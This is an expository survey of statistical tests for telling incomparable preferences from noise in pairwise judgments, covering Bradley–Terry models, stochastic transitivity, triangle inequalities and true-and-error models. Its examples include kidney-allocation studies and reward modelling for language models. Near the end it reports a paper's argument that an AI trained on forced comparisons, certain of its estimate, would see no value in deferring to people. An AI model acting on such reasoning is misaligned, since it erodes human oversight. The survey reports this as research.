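# Statistical Tests Separating Incomparability from Noise in Pairwise Judgments

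## Incomparability, indifference and error in pairwise judgments

In a pairwise judgment, a person decides which of two options is better, or which of them someone ought to choose. Economists and psychologists collect such judgments to learn what people value. Developers of language models collect them to train what Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a reward model of human preferences. The usual analyses assume that the person judging, the rater, has a ranking of the options and that any answer departing from it is a mistake. But some pairs may have no ranking, because the considerations conflict and nothing settles how much each should count. Philosophers call this incomparability, and economists call it incompleteness. A rater who has no ranking can give the same answers as a rater who has one and makes errors, and the tests in this field try to distinguish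 the two.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. A received 52.9 percent of all answers. This near-even split mostly reflects disagreement between people, since the average rater gave their own more frequent answer 86.4 percent of the time. But on contested pairs like this one, individuals ranged from always giving the same answer to splitting their answers evenly. At least five explanations would fit a rater who saw the two patients twenty times over two weeks and named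 A ten times and B ten times, in no particular order.

- The rater does rank the patients, but they are close, and random error in each evaluation tips the answer one way or the other.
- The rater is tired or inattentive, and some of the answers are clicks and not judgments. An easy pair would suffer from this as well.
- The presentation moves the answer. Perhaps the patient on the left has an advantage, or the feature at the top of the list gets extra weight.
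- The rater is indifferent. A and B have equally good claims, so it does not matter which of them an answer names.
- The rater cannot rank them. Ten more years of life count for B, the longer wait and the dependent count for A, and no amount of attention turns up a rate of exchange. This is principled incomparability.

People also change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, separate legitimate changes, such as those that come from exposure and reflection, from shifts due to fatigue or wandering attention. A rater who changed their mind once would give all the As before the change and all the Bs after it, or the reverse, so the example has the rater mix the two throughout.

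How an analyst may use the data depends on whether the rater's judgments reflect error, indifference or incomparability. Random error averages out with more repetitions. If the rater is indifferent between two patients, either answer is acceptable. But if the rater cannot rank the patients, no number of repetitions will reveal the rater's ranking, and any ranking the analyst reports is the analyst's own.

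### Strict preference, indifference and incomparability

A ≽ B means that the rater considers A at least as good as B. For any pair, the relation either holds or fails in each direction, which gives four cases.

| A ≽ B | B ≽ A | What the rater has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| holds | fails | strict preference for A, written A ≻ B |
| fails | holds | strict preference for B, written B ≻ A |
| holds | holds | indifference, written A ~ B |
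| fails | fails | incomparability |

The completeness axiom of standard economic theory excludes the last row. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, point out that economists often define rationality itself as completeness plus transitivity, so that a rater in the last row counts as irrational by definition. (Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.)

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases the rater prefers neither option. The small-improvement test uses A+, an improved version of A, to tell them apart. If A ~ B and A+ is strictly better than A, transitivity implies A+ ≻ B. If A and B are incomparable, A+ can be better than A and still be incomparable to B.

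All of these relations are relative to a standard. B may be the better candidate in terms of medical benefit but incomparable with A in terms of who should get the kidney, so a question that doesn't specify the standard can produce wavering answers even from a rater who has a definite view under each one. Ruth Chang stresses this point in *Hard Choices*, where she also distinguishes incomparability from incommensurability, the lack of a common unit. No unit measures both an apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being.

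Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued that two items can stand in a fourth positive relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equally good. Some apparently incomparable pairs would then be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replied that a central argument for parity relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Choice data offer little help in distinguishing parity from incomparability, because in both cases a small improvement to one item can fail to make it better than the other.

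### Ranking by unanimity

A rater can rank some pairs and not others without being confused. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theory that drops the assumption that any two options are comparable. In the form economists now use, the rater has a set U of utility functions where the standard theory has one:

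A ≽ B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U.

E stands for the expected value, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. If every function in U puts A at least as high as B, then A ≽ B. If some put A strictly higher and others put B strictly higher, the options are incomparable. Aumann (1964) qualified his earlier work in a correction under the same title, reporting that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem needed either a finite number of linear functions behind the ordering or a stronger technical assumption. Later economists extended and clarified the approach.

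Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which had circulated since 1986, applied the same idea to beliefs. Its decision maker has one utility function and a set Π of probability distributions, and strictly prefers one gamble to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in Π. Nielsen and Rigotti call Aumann's case imprecise tastes and Bewley's imprecise beliefs. A rater who doubts the forecast that B will gain 20 years has imprecise beliefs, and better medical evidence could help. Such evidence won't help a rater who accepts every forecast but doesn't know how much a year of waiting should count, because that rater's tastes are imprecise. In both versions, preferences are complete if the set has only one member.

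Two criteria are enough to see this at work. Keep only the years of life gained and the years on the waiting list, and let w be the number of life-years that one year of waiting is worth. Then

u(A) = 10 + 5w

u(B) = 20 + 3w

u(A) − u(B) = 2w − 10.

The patients are tied at w = 5, with B ahead at lower values and A ahead at higher ones. A rater who is sure that w is 3 will prefer B, and one who is sure that w is 5 will be indifferent. For a rater who finds every value from 2 to 8 defensible, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, because B leads by 6 at w = 2 and A leads by 6 at w = 8.

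If A gains one more year of life, the rater with w = 5 now strictly prefers A. For the rater with the range, the difference runs from −5 to 7, so the pair stays incomparable. A gain of seven years instead of one would make this rater prefer A too, because A would then lead by at least 1 at every value in the range. Incomparability in this model is therefore a matter of degree, and a large enough improvement always ends it.

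In this example, A and B can be equal for a rater with a range of weights only if the difference between them is zero at every w in the range, which requires the two patients to match on both criteria. Such a rater will almost never be indifferent between patients who differ.

### Random error around a ranking

The rival account keeps the complete ranking and adds noise. In a random-utility model each option has a fixed value u, the rater perceives that value plus a random error on each occasion, and the rater picks whichever option has the higher total. The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the errors. If the difference between the two errors follows the logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

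P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

Equal values give a probability of one half. A gap of 0.1 gives 0.525, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927, uses normally distributed errors:

P(A over B) = Φ((uA − uB) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. With suitable scaling the two curves nearly coincide, and most of what follows about one applies to the other.

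Boerstler and colleagues apply the model to patients by writing the log-odds of choosing A as a weighted sum of the differences between the patients' features, with weights estimated for each rater. Keswani and colleagues use the same sum to measure difficulty. The closer it is to zero, the harder they take the pair to be for that rater. This is sensible if the hard pairs are those in which the rater values the two patients about equally. But uA and uB are numbers, which must be either equal or ordered, so the model cannot represent the fourth row of the table above. It assigns a gap of about zero both to a rater torn between large opposing considerations and to one who sees no reason to prefer either patient.

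An even split also does not establish that the gap is zero. If the twenty answers were independent and the true probability of choosing A were 0.6, a ten–ten split would still occur about 12 percent of the time. It would occur about 18 percent of the time if the true probability were 0.5, so the evidence favours equality only weakly.

### Why one forced answer cannot identify its cause

Most surveys use a forced choice, which accepts only "A" or "B", and show each rater each pair once. An answer of "A" could then mean a clear preference for A, a slip by someone who prefers B, a careless click, a response to the layout, indifference, or an arbitrary pick by someone who could not rank the patients.

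If each rater answers only once, adding more raters does not help distinguish stable disagreement from randomness in each person's choice. A thousand people who split 530 to 470 could be 530 firm supporters of A and 470 firm supporters of B, or a thousand people who each choose A with probability 0.53. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because firm supporters would repeat their answers and many of the others would change theirs.

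*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives an example in which forced choice leads to a worse group decision. A community of three chooses between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. Each must name one option, and Basel and Cora both happen to name the playground, so the majority overrules Anna and nobody benefits. If they had been free to name both options, the trees would have won. If Basel and Cora were instead unable to rank the projects, their forced answers could look the same. But it would no longer follow that they would lose nothing if the trees were chosen, because the projects could fail to be equally good for them even though neither was better. A planner would need to know whether they were indifferent or unable to rank the projects.

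Bewley stated the general problem that choice behaviour cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. Someone who has chosen A over B will either accept or refuse a small bribe to switch. An analyst who infers preferences directly from choices will treat acceptance as a sign of near-indifference and refusal as a sign of strict preference, so no observation will be classed as incomparability.

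### What "principled" adds

Considerations conflict fairly often in this setting. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and found that clashes between values, such as long-term benefit and urgency, made pairs seem harder to judge. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

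Incomparability is principled when a rater who is attentive, informed and motivated to answer well still cannot rank a pair because of the conflict between the options. This excludes raters who would decide after reading the medical file, because they lack information, and those who would decide after a night's sleep, because they lack attention. The definition is demanding, since no experimenter can supply every relevant fact or unlimited time for thought. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that ignorance cannot explain every such case, because some concern matters on which the chooser is the authority, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them right now. The argument is persuasive for desserts, but she extends it to weightier choices partly by extrapolation. Ignorance remains a plausible explanation when raters judge strangers' claims to a kidney, where they have no special authority.

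### The assumption behind every test

Even a rater whose incomparability is principled will give an answer if the form requires one. The definitions above don't specify how the rater arrives at that answer. Nielsen and Rigotti observe that inferring incompleteness from choice patterns often requires a model of how people complete their preferences.

The rater who accepts any w from 2 to 8 will choose A half the time, whether they toss a mental coin or use a random value of w each time, with all values in the range equally likely. But a rater with a range from 2 to 6 who uses a random value of w will choose A only a quarter of the time. A Bradley–Terry analysis would then give a clear gap of about 1.1 in B's favour, although this rater cannot rank the pair either. A rater with a fixed tie-breaker will be perfectly consistent and appear to have a preference. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues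 interviewed proposed using certain features only as tie-breakers, so this habit is plausible.

Bewley assumed inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative. Under that assumption, incomparability becomes observable, because a rater who cannot compare A and B keeps whichever is the default. He stated that inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it. A rater who is merely swayed by defaults would show the same pattern, so framing remains a possible explanation.

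If raters can answer "I cannot rank them", the analyst no longer has to guess how they choose between patients when they have no ranking. The analyst must instead assume that raters recognise when they have no ranking and will say so even when naming a patient would be quicker.

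## What random-utility error predicts and when it can be rejected

Judgments of a single pair of patients cannot count against random-utility error, because whatever share of answers A receives, some gap between uA and uB would produce it. The model restricts the choice probabilities once the same rater also judges a third patient, C, because two gaps must then account for three probabilities. P(AB) is the probability that the rater picks A over B, and P(BC) and P(AC) are defined likewise.

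### One scale with common noise

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal uA − uB. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the log-odds add:

logit P(AC) = logit P(AB) + logit P(BC), where logit P = log[P / (1 − P)].

Suppose a rater chooses A over B 75 percent of the time and B over C 75 percent of the time, or odds of 3 to 1 for each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so the odds of choosing A over C must be 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Thurstone's model, which assumes normal errors, gives 0.91.

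If the rater in fact chooses A over C only 55 percent of the time, changing the shape of the curve won't make the model fit, as long as the choice probability rises with the gap and equals one half when the gap is zero. When P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, neither gap is negative, so the gap between A and C is at least as large as each of them. P(AC) must therefore be at least as large as both P(AB) and P(BC). This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. It has two weaker versions, and all three apply when P(AB) and P(BC) are at least one half.

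- Strong: P(AC) is at least the larger of P(AB) and P(BC).
- Moderate: P(AC) is at least the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC).
- Weak: P(AC) is at least one half.

The same grades serve for animals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses them to classify worms' choices between odours.

The weaker conditions matter because noise may differ from pair to pair. If the noise for A and B is normal with standard deviation σAB, then P(AB) = Φ((uA − uB) / σAB). A positive utility gap gives a probability above one half however the noise varies, so weak transitivity holds. Moderate transitivity holds as long as σAC is no larger than σAB + σBC. This is always true when each patient has their own normal error, even if the errors are correlated, because the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations.

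A true probability of 0.55 therefore rules out Bradley–Terry and every other model in which each patient has one value and one normal error. Noise specific to each pair could still produce it, but if the first two pairs are equally noisy, the noise for A and C would have to be almost eleven times as large.

### Mixtures of complete rankings

The errors might not be normally distributed. In the most permissive random-utility model, value plus error determines a ranking of the patients on each occasion, and the rater answers from that ranking. The model allows any probability distribution over the six possible rankings.

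Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate such a mixture with a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. On Mondays her order of preference is the alumni center (A), the library (B), then the coffee shop (C). On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Her probability of choosing A over C, P(AC), is therefore one third, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though her ranking is transitive every day.

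A mixture does have to obey one restriction. Whenever the ranking of the moment puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The first two must hold together with a probability of at least P(AB) + P(BC) − 1, so P(AC) cannot be lower than that. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

The second advisor in the story chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. His choices easily satisfy the weak transitivity condition. But if he chose by distance from a changing location, he would have to choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time, so he can't be using that rule. Neither condition implies the other, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) also note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*.

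For the rater with 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.95, and a mixture of orders can still produce these probabilities. For example, the rater could use the order ABC 55 percent of the time, BCA 20 percent, CAB 20 percent and CBA 5 percent. The last column of the table gives the share of all possible combinations of three probabilities that meet each condition, which is a rough guide to how restrictive the condition is.

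| Condition | P(AC) when the other two are 0.75 | Is 0.55 allowed? | Share of combinations allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 0.90 | no | 0 (a surface with no volume) |
| Strong transitivity | at least 0.75 | no | 1/4 |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 0.75 | no | 1/2 |
| Triangle inequality | at least 0.50 | yes | 2/3 |
| Weak transitivity | at least 0.50 | yes | 3/4 |

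With up to five options, forced-choice probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. With six or more, the probabilities must also satisfy further restrictions.

### Tversky's gambles and order-constrained tests

The best-known data on this question come from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Eight students compared five gambles in pairs. Each student saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, with decoy choices in between to keep them from remembering earlier answers, and had to choose one gamble every time. The gambles with larger prizes had lower chances of winning. In the version that Regenwetter and colleagues used in their own experiment, the gambles ranged from a 46 percent chance of $22.40 to a 29 percent chance of $28.00. Tversky expected people to overlook small differences in probability between neighbouring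 gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the two extremes and take the safer gamble, which would make their preferences cyclical.

Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it most of the time. He found cycles in some students' majority choices and concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences. But a majority cycle only violates weak stochastic transitivity, which the advisor also violates. Cycles can also appear by chance. If a rater is indifferent among three options and answers at random, the majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. With five options, at least one cycle will appear about 88 percent of the time, leaving aside exact ties. Regenwetter and colleagues suspect that some of Tversky's pairs were so close that students chose each gamble with a probability near one half, which makes chance cycles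 a serious worry.

Counting cycles doesn't solve the problem. Reversing a single pair in a ranking of 102 options creates one three-option cycle if the two options were two places apart, and 100 if they were at opposite ends. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, similarly objected to a brain-imaging study because its index of intransitivity was not based on any quantitative model of choice.

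In an order-constrained test, each condition defines a region in the space of choice probabilities. If the observed proportions lie inside the region, the condition fits perfectly. If they lie outside, the analyst finds the point in the region that makes the data most likely and compares its likelihood with that of the observed proportions. This point lies on the edge of the region, so the usual chi-square distribution gives the wrong p-value. If there is one inequality and the true probabilities lie exactly on its edge, about half of all samples will fall inside the region and give a statistic of zero. The correct distribution is then half zero and half chi-square. With several inequalities, it is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, called chi-bar-square, whose weights depend on the shape of the region near the best point.

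Rejecting strong transitivity can take more answers than rejecting Bradley–Terry. If the rater above gave 20 independent answers per pair and chose the first patient 15, 15 and 11 times, a likelihood-ratio test would reject Bradley–Terry (p ≈ 0.02), but the order-constrained test would not reject strong transitivity (p ≈ 0.11). With 40 answers per pair in the same proportions, the order-constrained test would also reject strong transitivity (p ≈ 0.03).

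Iverson and Falmagne applied the correct distribution to Tversky's data in 1985, and only one of his violations of weak transitivity remained significant. In 2005, a Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but they did not include mixtures of rankings among the models they compared. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested all 20 triangle inequalities jointly and found no significant violations in Tversky's data. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the answers of many people. Twelve violated the inequalities, four of them significantly at the 5 percent level, which is no more than false positives could explain.

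Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitivity was weak, but objected to the test because the triangle inequality uses only the overall proportions. Suppose a rater answers 100 blocks of questions, each containing all three pairs once. In 66 blocks the rater chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 the rater gives the opposite answers. The proportions for A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, so the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.98 and the rater passes, even though every block is a cycle. Detecting the cycles requires the pattern of answers within each block.

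Birnbaum also questioned the assumptions that repeated answers are independent and that their probabilities stay fixed. In the new experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in repetitions that were close together than in those far apart. This would be very unlikely (p = 0.004) if their choice probabilities had been stable. Birnbaum prefers the true-and-error model, in which a person has fixed preferences within a block and makes independent errors.

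This objection affects the p-values more than the inequality itself. If a rater's mixture of rankings drifts over time, the average is still a mixture of rankings, so it still satisfies the inequality. But dependent answers usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones, and sometimes more, so a test that assumes independence can produce p-values that are too small or too large.

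One of the 18 participants made choices that are hard to explain as noise. This person chose gamble C over B 80 percent of the time, D over C 85 percent and E over D 90 percent, but E over B only 20 percent. The sum of the first three proportions minus the last is 2.35, and no mixture of rankings can exceed 2. Birnbaum calculated a probability of 0.008 for a cyclical pattern as frequent as this person's, but warned that the result may not be real because there were five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

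Patients' choices can also be unstable without being intransitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied the triangle inequalities to the choices of people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose 15 times from each of ten pairs.

Song and colleagues tested 20 language models on Tversky's gambles. They read the choice probabilities directly from the models' outputs, so sampling error was not an issue. They reported substantial violations of transitivity in many models. One of their criteria, which moderate transitivity already implies, requires P(AC) to be at least 0.75 whenever P(AB) and P(BC) are. The rater whose P(AC) is 0.55 fails it but could still have a complete ranking on every occasion, so failing this criterion is not by itself a sign of cyclical preferences.

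### Noise that looks like incomparability

Rejecting a common-noise scale is not good evidence of incomparability, because raters with complete rankings may judge some pairs more noisily than others. For example, two patients who differ only in waiting time are easy to compare, while two who differ in five ways give the rater more opportunities for error.

Correlated errors can have the same effect. Suppose a rater values A and B equally, and A+ a tenth of a unit more. The error for each patient has a standard deviation of 1. The errors for A and A+ have a correlation of 0.999, because the two descriptions are almost identical and the rater misjudges both in the same way. The error for B is independent of both. This rater will choose A+ over A 99 percent of the time, A over B 50 percent of the time, and A+ over B 53 percent of the time. Strong transitivity fails badly, and improving A barely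 changes how often it is chosen over B. A rater who couldn't rank A and B might answer the same way, but this rater has a complete ranking, with A+ first and the other two tied.

Conflicting considerations can also produce intransitive judgments without incomparability. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) attribute natural intransitivity to different aspects of the options prevailing in different comparisons. A rater who switches between aspects might be unable to weigh them against each other, or might just be attending to whichever one stands out.

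### Forced answers that look like noise

The opposite mistake is to treat incomparability as ordinary error. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved a result about forced choices between incomparable options. Their rater is fully rational and has two utility functions, u1 and u2, that favour different options.

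Benavoli and colleagues assume that the rater picks the option with the higher weighted average w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2. For each forced choice, the rater draws a new weight w from a Beta distribution with mean t and strength parameter s. A large s keeps the weights close to t and allows a normal approximation.

Let d1 be A's lead over B on u1, and d2 its lead on u2, with a negative number meaning that A is behind. A's lead on the weighted average is then d2 + w(d1 − d2). With w approximately normal, this gives

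P(AB) ≈ Φ( [t·d1 + (1 − t)·d2] / (τ·|d1 − d2|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

This is Thurstone's formula with pair-specific noise. The numerator is the gap on a single scale, which is the average of the two utilities at the usual weight. The denominator acts as the noise and grows as the two utilities disagree more about the pair. A rational rater with two utilities therefore looks like a rater with one utility who makes mistakes, if the observer sees only forced answers.

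Suppose t = 0.5 and s = 25, so that τ = 0.1. If A leads by 1.5 on the first utility and 0.5 on the second, its average lead is 1 and the rater always chooses it. If A leads by 10 on the first and trails by 8 on the second, its average lead is again 1, but the rater chooses it only about 71 percent of the time. A common-noise model would require the same percentage for both pairs, so an analyst could reject it by comparing the two percentages.

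In other cases the disguise is nearly perfect. Keep the same t and s, and give three patients these utilities.

| Patient | u1 | u2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| B | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| C | 15.0 | 0 |

In every pair, one patient is better on u1 and the other is better on u2, so this rater cannot rank either above the other. When forced to choose, the rater still favours A over B about 76 percent of the time, B over C about 75 percent, and A over C about 91 percent. Thurstone's model with common noise also predicts 91 percent for the third pair from the first two figures, so no test on these three pairs would detect the incomparability.

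The mechanism can violate strong transitivity, but with only two utilities it cannot violate moderate transitivity, so it could not produce the earlier values of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55. Three or more conflicting utilities could produce them. A rater of this kind never violates the triangle inequality, however many utilities there are, because each draw of the weights yields a complete ranking.

Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this rater from one who has a single utility but can't detect small differences. The second rater will decline to choose, if allowed to, whenever the gap is too small to notice. When forced to choose, they will make ordinary Thurstone errors, and the visible difference between the two raters disappears.

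The proof shows that one way of answering would look like noise, but whether people answer that way is an empirical question. Benavoli and colleagues cite other random ways of choosing that have a similar effect. They conclude that an AI system that learns from forced comparisons will treat a rational person as error-prone, and that if it is also certain of its estimate of what the person wants, it will assign no benefit to deferring to them.

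The data used to train reward models rarely allow anyone to test the conditions above, because each response typically appears in only one comparison, which leaves no triples of responses to test them on. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that Bradley–Terry assumes in this setting that every response to a prompt has one fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow the same logistic distribution for every pair.

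### What a rejection or a good fit licenses

A rater whose choices violate additive log-odds or strong transitivity does not have a single scale with common noise. They may still have a complete ranking, with errors that are correlated or depend on the pair. Violating moderate transitivity also rules out both the two-utility rater just described and normal errors attached to the options.

A violation of the triangle inequality is stronger evidence, because no mixture of complete rankings can explain it. But it does not show whether the rater has cyclical preferences or incomplete ones that they complete in different ways for different pairs. Suppose someone always chooses A+ over A but cannot rank either against B. When forced, they choose A over B 60 percent of the time and A+ over B 50 percent of the time. The left-hand side is then 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which violates the inequality even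 though the person's actual preferences are not cyclical. *Extracting preference relations from data* (2025) explains that asking about each pair once with forced choice makes the recorded relation complete by construction, so Regenwetter and colleagues caution that a violation may reflect the assumption of complete rankings rather than a failure of transitivity.

A good fit to Bradley–Terry justifies using the scale to predict similar choices, but not concluding that the rater can rank the options, since the three incomparable patients above fit almost as well as any real ranking would. Passing the triangle inequality justifies even less, because it doesn't identify the mixture. The proportions 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55 fit the mixture given earlier and fit equally well a mixture of ABC 50 percent of the time, BCA 25 percent, CAB 20 percent and ACB 5 percent. They also don't show whether the rater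 keeps one ranking for a whole session or adopts a new one at every question, so the analyst has to check the order of the answers to find out.

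## Asking the same question again: what switching shows

A rater who remembers naming Patient A five minutes ago can name A again without looking at the patients, so experimenters usually hide their repeats. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes a design in which each block of about 50 questions contains the pair twice, with many other questions in between as fillers. Another 50 or so choices separate one block from the next, and the blocks can fall on different days. (Experimenters who want to know whether people vary their answers on purpose do the opposite and announce the repeats.)

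When a question is repeated, the two options often swap sides. If they stayed in place, someone who always clicked left would look perfectly consistent. With the sides swapped, that person always picks a different option the second time, while someone who clicks at random picks the same option half the time.

### How often two answers should differ

Suppose a rater names A with probability p each time, and the answers are independent. The two answers differ if the rater names A and then B, or B and then A, so

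P(switch) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The rate is 18 percent if p is 0.9, 48 percent if p is 0.6 and 50 percent if p is 0.5. It changes little when p is near 0.5, so it is a poor guide to whether a rater leans slightly towards A or not at all.

Asking again is much better at distinguishing disagreement between people from wavering within each person. Of the thousand people who split 530 to 470, none would switch if each firmly supported one patient, and about 498 would if each named A with probability 0.53 each time. More generally, if the raters' probabilities of naming A have mean m and variance V, the expected switching rate is 2m(1 − m) − 2V. So if 200 people switch, V is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for firm supporters and 0 for people who all have the same probability.

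But 200 switches among 1,000 people could come from two different populations. In the first, everyone has a firm view but slips about 11 percent of the time. In the second, 600 people never slip and the other 400 choose at random with equal odds. Asking twice more would help distinguish them, because about 6 percent of the first population would split their four answers evenly, compared with 15 percent of the second.

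Studies with many repeats often report response stability, the share of answers that match the rater's most frequent one. This measure depends on the number of repeats. A rater who answers at random has an expected stability of 75 percent with two answers, 69 percent with five and 59 percent with twenty. Another measure is the share of all pairs of a rater's answers to the same question that differ, and its expected value does not depend on the number of repeats. For the rater who named A ten times in twenty, this share is 100 out of 190, or 53 percent.

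### The true-and-error model

In Birnbaum's true-and-error model, a rater truly prefers either A or B in any one session, and q is the probability that the rater prefers A. Each answer differs from the true preference with probability e, which is below one half, and the errors are independent of each other. Misreading the question or pressing the wrong button counts as an error, but a real change of preference does not.

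Suppose the pair appears twice in each session. A rater who truly prefers A answers AA by making no errors, and a rater who truly prefers B answers AA by making two. The same reasoning gives all four patterns:

P(AA) = q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e²

P(AB) = P(BA) = e(1 − e)

P(BB) = qe² + (1 − q)(1 − e)²

Switching takes exactly one error, whichever patient the rater prefers, so q drops out and the switching rate is 2e(1 − e). An analyst who observes a rate s can solve for the error rate:

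e = [1 − √(1 − 2s)] / 2.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of 18 percent switching. The square root is then 0.8, so e is 0.10. The analyst can then find q from the difference between the two consistent patterns:

P(AA) − P(BB) = (2q − 1)(1 − 2e).

Some earlier models used the same error rate for every pair. With repeats, the analyst can measure a separate error rate for each pair instead of inferring it from violations of transitivity. The method fails as switching approaches 50 percent, because the right-hand side of the last equation then approaches zero for any q, and the analyst can no longer tell from the data whether the rater had a true preference.

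### Testing for independence

Independent errors generally don't make the answers independent in this model. If a rater truly prefers A in some sessions and B in others, an answer of A makes a second A in the same session more likely. Critics claimed that the model either implied independent answers or could not be tested. Birnbaum replied with four invented data sets, each of which can represent 100 sessions that include the same pair twice.

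| AA | AB | BA | BB | Are the answers independent? | Does the true-and-error model fit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 | yes | yes |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | no | yes |
| 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 | yes | no |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 | no | no |

To test independence, the analyst multiplies the overall proportions. In the 30–10–10–50 data, the rater chooses A 40 percent of the time in each version of the question, so independent answers would give AA in 16 sessions, not 30. The chi-square statistic is 34.0, far above the 1 percent critical value of 6.63. The true-and-error model fits these data perfectly if the rater truly prefers B in 63 percent of sessions and has an error rate of 0.11. It fits the 16–24–24–36 data if the rater truly prefers B in every session and has an error rate of 0.4.

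The model fails for the other two data sets because AB is much more common than BA. Something other than random error must be moving the answers towards B, perhaps the change of position or second thoughts during the session. With a single pair, this asymmetry is almost all the test can detect.

### Error or a changed preference

Repeats within a session estimate the error rate, and repeats in different sessions also pick up changes of preference. Let d be the probability that the rater's true preference differs between two sessions. If it does differ, the two answers differ when both are correct or both are errors, which has probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Writing s for the switching rate within sessions, the rate between sessions is therefore

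s + d(1 − 2s).

If a rater switches 18 percent of the time within sessions and 34 percent between them, d is 0.16/0.64, or 0.25, so the rater's true preference differs in a quarter of all pairs of sessions. An analyst who had only the between-session repeats would attribute all the switching to error and estimate e at 0.22.

The order of the sessions is also informative. In another of Birnbaum's invented examples, a person names A both times in each of the first 8 blocks and B both times in each of the next 12. Independent answers with these proportions would switch within a block 48 percent of the time, but this person never does. Birnbaum's correlation test correlates the number of reversals between two blocks with how far apart they are. Here the correlation is 0.94, because blocks that are further apart differ more. A companion test uses the variance of the number of reversals, which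 is higher than independence predicts if a rater changes many answers together. Birnbaum and Bahra observed people who reversed all 20 of their choices between two blocks. If the answers were independent with fixed probabilities, the chance of this for any given pair of blocks would be at most about one in a million.

Birnbaum applied these tests to real choices in a 2021 experiment. Students answered 12 questions about gambles twice in each of 30 sessions, with the positions swapped. Two of the 24 students repeated their choice only 51 and 54 percent of the time and chose an obviously worse gamble about half the time, so Birnbaum excluded them from the analysis. The other 22 repeated their choice within a session a median of 90 percent of the time. Twelve of them significantly violated independence, and the correlation between reversals and distance was positive for 21. Birnbaum and Wan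 (2020), in *MARTER*, model such patterns as true preferences that drift over time.

All 30 sessions took place within two hours, at about four minutes each. They could reveal drift over an afternoon, but they reveal little about whether preferences last from one week to the next. The true-and-error model also failed at the 1 percent level for three of the 22 students, more than chance would explain. Longer studies are demanding. *Individual true and error model* (2020) points out that analysing individuals accurately takes large samples and often several sessions of an hour or more.

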